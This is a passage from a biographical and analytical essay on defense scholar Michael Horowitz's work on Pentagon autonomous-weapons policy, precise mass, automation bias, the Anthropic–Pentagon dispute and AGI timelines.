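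Some of Human Rights Watch's criticisms of the new wording are weaker. It argued that the revised definition of an "unintended engagement" might cover only attacks on the wrong target and leave out other harm to civilians, but it quoted the definition without the last part, which includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". It also objected that the Pentagon now promised "sufficient confidence" that weapons would work properly, when in 2012 it had promised to "ensure" this, but the new section on testing still uses "ensure".

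The removal of the word "control" is harder to judge. The 2012 text contained a warning about "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the revision dropped that phrase. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. Designers must still guard against outsiders interfering with a weapon, but the change moved the text further from "meaningful human control". The United States had repeatedly objected to the word "control" in international talks.

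Horowitz defended the directive at CSIS in January 2024, though not in reply to Human Rights Watch. He said that getting several under secretaries and the vice chairman to approve a weapon twice was a "huge bureaucratic lift" and showed how seriously the department took the matter. He also said that the military had the strongest interest in safe weapons, because commanders cannot use a weapon they do not trust. He added that every weapon, autonomous or not, had to comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

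The argument from self-interest has merit but is incomplete. A military that wants reliable weapons still fields unreliable ones if it rushes testing to keep up with rivals, the danger Horowitz and Scharre had raised in 2021. Horowitz's defense also does not answer the moral objection.

Outsiders also had little way to check how the review worked. In January 2023, a Pentagon official refused to tell campaigners whether any weapon had been through it. That November, a spokeswoman would not say whether the department was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Associated Press). Horowitz's procedure may be a serious check on dangerous weapons, but the public record from his time in office does not show whether it stopped or changed one.

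### The order to rewrite the directive

The 2023 version stayed in effect after the administration that wrote it left office. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a new update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, and required a review every year after that, a large change for a policy that had gone a decade between major revisions.

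The memorandum does not specify which parts of the directive to change. It orders national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, and two senior reviews by three officials could easily look like such a barrier. But the memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, defining controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system.

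Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona was worried about the speed of the rewrite. In a June 12 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) called the 2023 directive the Pentagon's core policy on the subject and asked what would protect American troops and foreign civilians if the new version shortened testing. He also warned that an allied country might restrict American bases or flights if an autonomous weapon harmed civilians there, so an enemy could gain by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

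By July, a Senate panel had approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Later that month, with the Pentagon's update still pending, Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) that the existing definitions should be updated rather than replaced. Tan also thought that people still could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. If so, the 2023 revision clarified the procedure but did not end the confusion Horowitz had wanted to resolve.

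### The Political Declaration

In February 2023, a few weeks after the Pentagon released the revised directive, the United States issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Countries that endorse it make a political commitment but take on no new legal obligation. In Horowitz's summary for CSIS, the main commitments are to follow international humanitarian law, test and evaluate systems properly, and accept a set of governance measures that Pentagon policy describes in more detail.

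Horowitz helped promote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. In June 2023 he told a Washington audience that the United States was working to get other countries to endorse it, as Clark reported in *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence*. By January 9, 2024, it had 51 endorsers, including the United States, and Horowitz stressed that they were "not just the usual suspects". He hoped to convene them in the first half of that year.

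China and Russia had not endorsed the declaration, and neither had India, Pakistan or Iran when Bajak wrote in November 2023. These absences matter more than the number of endorsers if the declaration is meant to serve the same purpose as the confidence-building measures for rivals that Horowitz had proposed at Penn. Horowitz answered that every country, rivals included, benefits from military AI that behaves predictably. That gives China and Russia a reason to test their systems, but not much reason to endorse an American document. The declaration could still be useful among its endorsers, for example by giving countries with no policy of their own a model to copy.

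After he left office, Horowitz said in *Perry World House Q&A* (Horowitz, 2024) that one of the declaration's inspirations was an article he had written with a Perry World House research fellow after a workshop there. He did not name the article, but his description fits his work with Lauren Kahn, including their January 2021 proposal to the incoming Biden administration.

Other accounts give the declaration a wider origin. Allen described it as a joint product of the Defense and State Departments, and Horowitz himself told CSIS that people throughout the government had produced it. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States had also proposed a voluntary "code of conduct" for autonomous weapons in multilateral talks in 2021 and won little support. The government therefore wanted a voluntary agreement before Horowitz joined the Pentagon. Horowitz claimed only that the article was one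 inspiration among several, which is compatible with this history. But the claim rests on his own word, and it does not specify which parts of the declaration, if any, came from the article.

US nuclear policy also came to resemble the pledge Horowitz and Scharre had proposed in 2021, that humans would make launch decisions. By 2024, the Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of US nuclear policy, required human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France had joined the United States in a similar public commitment. Horowitz invited other nuclear powers to follow. He did not claim credit for the policy, and said it made explicit what several military commanders had already implied.

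### Replicator and AUKUS

Horowitz had a supporting role in Replicator, an initiative Hicks announced in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, led it. Horowitz's office helped identify which systems the military needed and checked that the choices fit a defense strategy focused on China. He told CSIS that militaries no longer had to choose between accuracy and numbers and often needed "precise mass", a phrase that became central to his later writing.

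In that interview Horowitz, who had helped to run Replicator, also said it was on track to meet its goal. He made this forecast less than six months after the program began. Two months before the interview, Bajak had reported that the program's funding was uncertain and its details vague. Horowitz later listed Replicator among the highlights of his time at the Pentagon, and described everything he had accomplished there as teamwork.

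The Pentagon has since given autonomous weapons a larger place in its organization. By June 2026 it had a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and Gallego copied the group's director on his letter. In September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together, according to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines to firm up the command, Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

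The third part of Horowitz's job was AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its largest project is to help Australia acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines, but the three countries also work together on AI and other technology. They jointly tested a drone swarm in England in April 2023. All three fly the P-8, a patrol aircraft that hunts submarines, and their teams were developing an algorithm to let each country's aircraft use data from the others' sonar buoys.

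Export rules were one of the main obstacles to this work. Australia's ambassador had also complained of a "frozen middle" in the Pentagon bureaucracy. Congress passed a law that let the three countries trade much defense equipment without licenses if the State Department found the Australian and British export controls good enough. Horowitz counted this among the achievements of his term, although he acknowledged that it depended much more on the State Department's authority than the Pentagon's. The governments announced the license-free trade in mid-August 2024, about a week after he left office.

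## Return to Penn and public work since August 2024

Horowitz resumed the directorship of Perry World House on August 14, 2024, six days after his Pentagon post ended. Michael Weisberg, a Penn philosophy professor, had run the institute while Horowitz was on leave, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Perry World House director returns to Penn following U.S. Department of Defense*. Horowitz also holds Penn's Richard Perry professorship. Outside Penn, he is a senior fellow for technology and innovation at the Council on Foreign Relations and a senior advisor at WestExec.

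Perry World House (2024) announced that Horowitz would direct the institute and lead its work on security, defense and emerging technologies. The institute divides its work into climate, democracy, human rights and security. In November 2025 it published a report, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, with accompanying essays.

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, wrote one of the essays, *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, at approximately zero for 2027, 2030 or even 2041. He worried more about officials who expect too much of AI and end up in long wars that it fails to win. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise identifies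 the way people rely on military AI as the main danger. Horowitz shares that concern but has not put the odds of AGI nearly as low as Lindsay does.

### Precise mass

Most of Horowitz's writing on weapons since he left government develops the idea of precise mass, his term for accurate weapons cheap enough to use in large numbers. He set it out in "Battles of Precise Mass", in the November/December 2024 issue of *Foreign Affairs*.

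Militaries once had to choose between accuracy and numbers because accuracy was expensive. In the 1970s, NATO could not match the Soviet Union tank for tank, so the Pentagon's Assault Breaker program looked for ways to destroy the second and later waves of a Soviet attack with precise long-range weapons. The public saw what such weapons could do in the 1991 Gulf War. The United States then accepted smaller forces with better weapons, and its air force and navy now have about a third as many aircraft and ships as in 1965.

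The choice made sense while few other countries could afford precision. Since then, sensors and guidance systems have become much cheaper, and anyone can buy satellite services and AI that only advanced militaries once had. Horowitz gives these prices:

| Weapon | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian tactical surveillance drone | A few hundred dollars |
| Ukrainian strike drone with a range of over 500 miles | Up to $30,000 |
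| Iranian-made Shahed-136 attack drone | $10,000–$50,000 |
| American JASSM-ER cruise missile | $1 million–$2 million |

A country could buy 20 to 100 Shaheds for the low estimate of one JASSM-ER's price. The Shahed is slower and has a much smaller warhead, so comparing prices alone overstates its value, but an attacker can afford to lose most of them.

Horowitz's main evidence is the war in Ukraine, where each side was using, and sometimes losing, thousands of drones a week. Russian jamming had also made some of Ukraine's best American weapons, including GPS-guided shells, less effective. Ukraine estimated that its naval campaign, which relied heavily on robotic boats, had damaged or destroyed a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. In a December 2024 article for War on the Rocks, Horowitz and Joshua Schwartz added the example of the Houthis in Yemen, who make their own versions of the Shahed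 drone. Houthi attacks in the Red Sea cost shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars.

A standard model of naval combat helps explain why numbers matter so much. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a US Army War College article, credits Horowitz with highlighting the spread of the technology but finds that he leaves part of its impact unexplained. To fill the gap, it draws on several theories, including the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer. In their simplest form:

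ships lost = (incoming missiles − missiles shot down) ÷ hits needed to disable a ship

Suppose ten ships can each shoot down four missiles, and two hits disable a ship. A salvo of 40 missiles disables no ships, but a salvo of 50, only a quarter larger, disables half the fleet. Cheap weapons can use up the defenders' interceptors so that a few expensive missiles get through, which is how Horowitz describes Russia's mixed attacks on Ukraine.

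Cheap interceptors would weaken the argument because, in the same equation, they would raise the number of missiles each defender can stop and shrink the advantage. Horowitz expects militaries to look for such defenses, perhaps lasers, and accepts that they would change warfare again. His case therefore depends on attack staying cheaper than defense, and he cannot show that this will hold in wars after 2024.

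Horowitz cites the costs of Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at a reported cost of $80 million and the defense cost about $1 billion. These figures are less persuasive than they look, because Israel and its partners stopped almost all of the drones and missiles, and the fair comparison for Israel is between the cost of the interceptors and the damage they prevented. Horowitz is more convincing when he says that even a rich country could not pay for such a defense 20 or 30 times.

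*Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, raises a broader objection, that Western countries have put too much faith in machines over human mass and that uncrewed systems will not make war cheaper, more controllable or more precise. It also argues that fear and honor will still drive people to fight, so wars between machines may be easier to start and harder to end.

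Horowitz can accept much of this, since he wrote that cheap drones complement tanks and infantry and that wars may last for years. But he claims that the cost of destroying each target will fall. Even if it does, the whole war may not be cheaper, because militaries may attack more targets. That is the best objection to any suggestion that precise mass saves money, but it doesn't refute his point about the spread of striking power.

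In some of his writing, Horowitz assessed the work of the Pentagon, where he had been an official. He described Replicator as the most prominent American investment in precise mass and repeated the Pentagon's assurance that it was on schedule. He later said in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, that Ukraine, the Red Sea and the fighting between Israel and Iran "definitively show" a change in the character of warfare. In March 2026, he and Kahn extended the argument to that year's war in Iran.

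### Testimony on China's underwater drones

On March 2, 2026, Horowitz testified for the first time before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The agenda for the hearing, *Part of Your World* (2026), lists him and Michael Studeman, a retired rear admiral, on a panel about China's strategy and undersea capabilities.

Horowitz (2026) cited precise mass in his written testimony and discussed China's uncrewed undersea vehicles. He argued that they can strengthen deterrence because an opponent does not know their location, payload or mission. This advantage is distinct from low cost, and even a few hidden vehicles can make a rival navy more cautious.

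He dated China's systematic investment to the early 2010s. In 2019, a Chinese professional society counted 159 active research projects on undersea vehicles at more than 40 universities. By 2021, at least 48 universities and 45 companies were taking part. These figures are good evidence of effort but little help in judging whether the Chinese navy can use the vehicles well. Horowitz drew this distinction between buying technology and adopting it in his first book.

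He applied the idea of precise mass to the U.S. Navy that May in "The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There", for War on the Rocks.

### Who trusts the machine too much

Horowitz's other main subject is how people behave when AI advises them. Researchers have found that people can err in two opposite ways, by relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or by rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is good (algorithm aversion). Algorithm aversion tends to grow as the stakes rise.

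In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked whether a person's knowledge of AI predicts which error they make. The article appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in March 2024, while Horowitz was still at the Pentagon. They ran a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in the United States and eight other countries, chosen here as a group with AI industries of different sizes. Respondents classified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how competent the adviser seemed.

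People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, then leveled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overestimate their ability. People's answers also depended on how difficult the task was, how much they trusted AI in general and how competent the adviser was said to be.

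The result matters for training because a short course could in principle make a cautious beginner overconfident. The experiment cannot show that it would, because Horowitz and Kahn measured how much people already knew about AI and did not assign anyone to learn more. People who seek out AI may differ from others in ways besides knowledge. The respondents were also members of the public with nothing at stake, while an officer who misidentifies an aircraft may kill someone.

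*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) examines how AI could affect the risk of nuclear war, the setting where overreliance on AI would be most dangerous. Feared causes include machine miscalculation, accidents, and wars that move too fast for people to stop them escalating.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's request to use its AI model Claude for "all lawful purposes". On March 4 the Pentagon formally notified the company that it was a supply chain risk to national security, a step the Pentagon had never taken against an American company, according to *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026). President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

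Horowitz told The Atlantic that Anthropic and the Pentagon did not trust each other, in a comment reproduced in Salisbury CND's *PWH Faculty Director Michael C. Horowitz In the News on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic doubted that the Pentagon would always use its technology appropriately, and the Pentagon doubted that Anthropic would allow every relevant use.

He gave a fuller account to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview for the ChinaTalk podcast. The headline credits Horowitz with writing Directive 3000.09, though he worked only on its revision. He thought Anthropic was right that large language models were not ready to run autonomous weapons, and he doubted that one would pass the Pentagon's review. Testers do not yet have good methods for judging such models when a mistake could kill people.

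He complained that the company's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" was too loose, having made a similar complaint about terminology in 2015. Some autonomy is already routine in weapons, and some drones in Ukraine can now finish an attack by themselves if jamming cuts the pilot's link in the last kilometer.

Horowitz called the dispute unnecessary because, as far as he knew, the Pentagon had not been asking Anthropic for autonomous weapons. He had been out of government for a year and a half, so his view is an informed opinion, not firsthand evidence.

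Schneider pressed Horowitz on what would restrain a defense secretary who ignored the law. Horowitz answered that this would be a reason not to work with the Pentagon at all, and had nothing to do with autonomous weapons in particular. His logic is right, but it doesn't address Anthropic's main worry. The contract dispute was about the words "all lawful purposes", and a supplier that accepts them has to trust the customer's reading of the law.

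He was also fairly sympathetic to distinguishing between AI that runs in the cloud and AI that runs on the weapon itself. An autonomous weapon usually has no data link once launched, so a model available only through the cloud cannot control it. Restricting a company's model to the cloud would keep it out of autonomous weapons, but would still allow the use that worries Horowitz most, which is advising commanders. Commanders already have tools such as the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and may offer increasingly specific recommendations. Senior leaders may lack the kind of training and set procedures for AI advice that troops in the field have for their weapons.

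Horowitz said the danger was senior decision-makers who are "uninformed about AI" and trust it too much. But in his own experiment, the least informed respondents tended to distrust AI, and overreliance appeared among those who knew a little more. So a general who has seen a few impressive demonstrations may be a bigger risk than one who has never used the system.

Horowitz also considered worries about mass surveillance with AI legitimate, though he worried more about other agencies than about the Pentagon. In a June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he and Vinh Nguyen assessed the White House memorandum that ordered a new update of Directive 3000.09.

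### AGI and the case for adoption

Horowitz has long treated AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a bomb. He made this argument in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, and in June 2025 he argued in AI Frontiers against modeling AI governance on nuclear non-proliferation. He also wrote "What America Gets Wrong About the AI Race" with Radha Iyengar Plumb, a former head of the Pentagon's AI office.

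That September, he and Kahn published *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* in *Foreign Affairs*. (An online copy carries the byline of Eric Vandenbroeck, who reposted it.) They argued that AGI was probably not close and, separately, that the United States would gain more from putting existing AI to use than from racing to build AGI first.

On timing, they pointed out that researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows what would count as reaching it. They also said that the best language models still had many of the weaknesses of 2022 models, including shallow reasoning, poor long-term memory and false statements. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August, looked to them like a normal advance. They expected progress to be gradual "for now, and possibly forever".

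This claim has aged badly. By late 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so "shallow reasoning" no longer describes them. These results do not strictly refute Horowitz and Kahn, who gave no date for AGI, and the lack of an agreed definition of AGI is still a problem for policymakers. But even without a definition, governments can see that AI systems have improved much faster than the article led readers to expect.

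Horowitz and Kahn supported the claim about adoption with historical examples. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1799, but most homes had no power outlets until many decades later, and no country captured all the benefits of electricity. Nicholas Otto, a German, built the modern combustion engine in 1876, yet Ford dominated the early car market through better production. Horowitz and Kahn thought China had understood the importance of adoption. Its AI Plus Initiative aims for widespread use of AI across industries by 2027, while Washington was lagging on computing power, data systems and training. They recommended teaching officials about AI, including automation bias, and spending billions of dollars on procurement.

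They did not want the government to stop thinking about AGI, and noted that money for research and electricity would help both goals. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) summarized their advice as investing in adoption at least as much as in AGI.

Their evidence from business is weaker. They cited estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88% of pilots never reach production. Some of those projects may have failed, as they suggest, because the AI was hard to integrate or did not suit the problem. Others may have failed because the models were not good enough, a problem that better models would fix.

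The opposing view is that AI does not spread like electricity. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that safety rules will keep adoption slow in high-consequence work, and cites a highly influential website that released an untested AI update. If adoption is fast, whoever has the best model can use it before rivals catch up.

A second, more serious difference is that AI can help build better AI, whereas electricity did not design better generators. Lindsay noted in 2025 that Anthropic's developers were already using Claude to write software for new versions of Claude, though he doubted that humans could leave the process entirely. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading labs' code and doing a growing share of their research. This kind of progress requires adoption at only a few companies, so slow adoption elsewhere does little to hold it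 back.

A frontier model can also affect security before most organizations have it. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. In an article that month, Gordon Goldstein called Mythos an inflection point for AI and global security (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026).

Even so, the adoption claim has held up much better than the one about timing. The Anthropic dispute supports it, because the Pentagon gave up an available, leading model over contract terms and trust. Armed forces also have to test AI, connect it to their data and train people to use it. But Horowitz and Kahn mistakenly treated the frontier and adoption as more separate than they are. When models improve this quickly, a military that adopts slowly falls further behind with each release, and a country without access to the best models has less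 worth adopting.

Horowitz's later comments show no clear change of mind. In April 2026 he co-wrote an article on what a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek meant for US-China rivalry, so he was following the frontier closely. A month later, in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, he said that AI is in some ways "the thing that we can never actually achieve". The *Foreign Affairs* article had made much the same point with an old joke from the head of MIT's AI lab, that the real definition of AI was "almost implemented".
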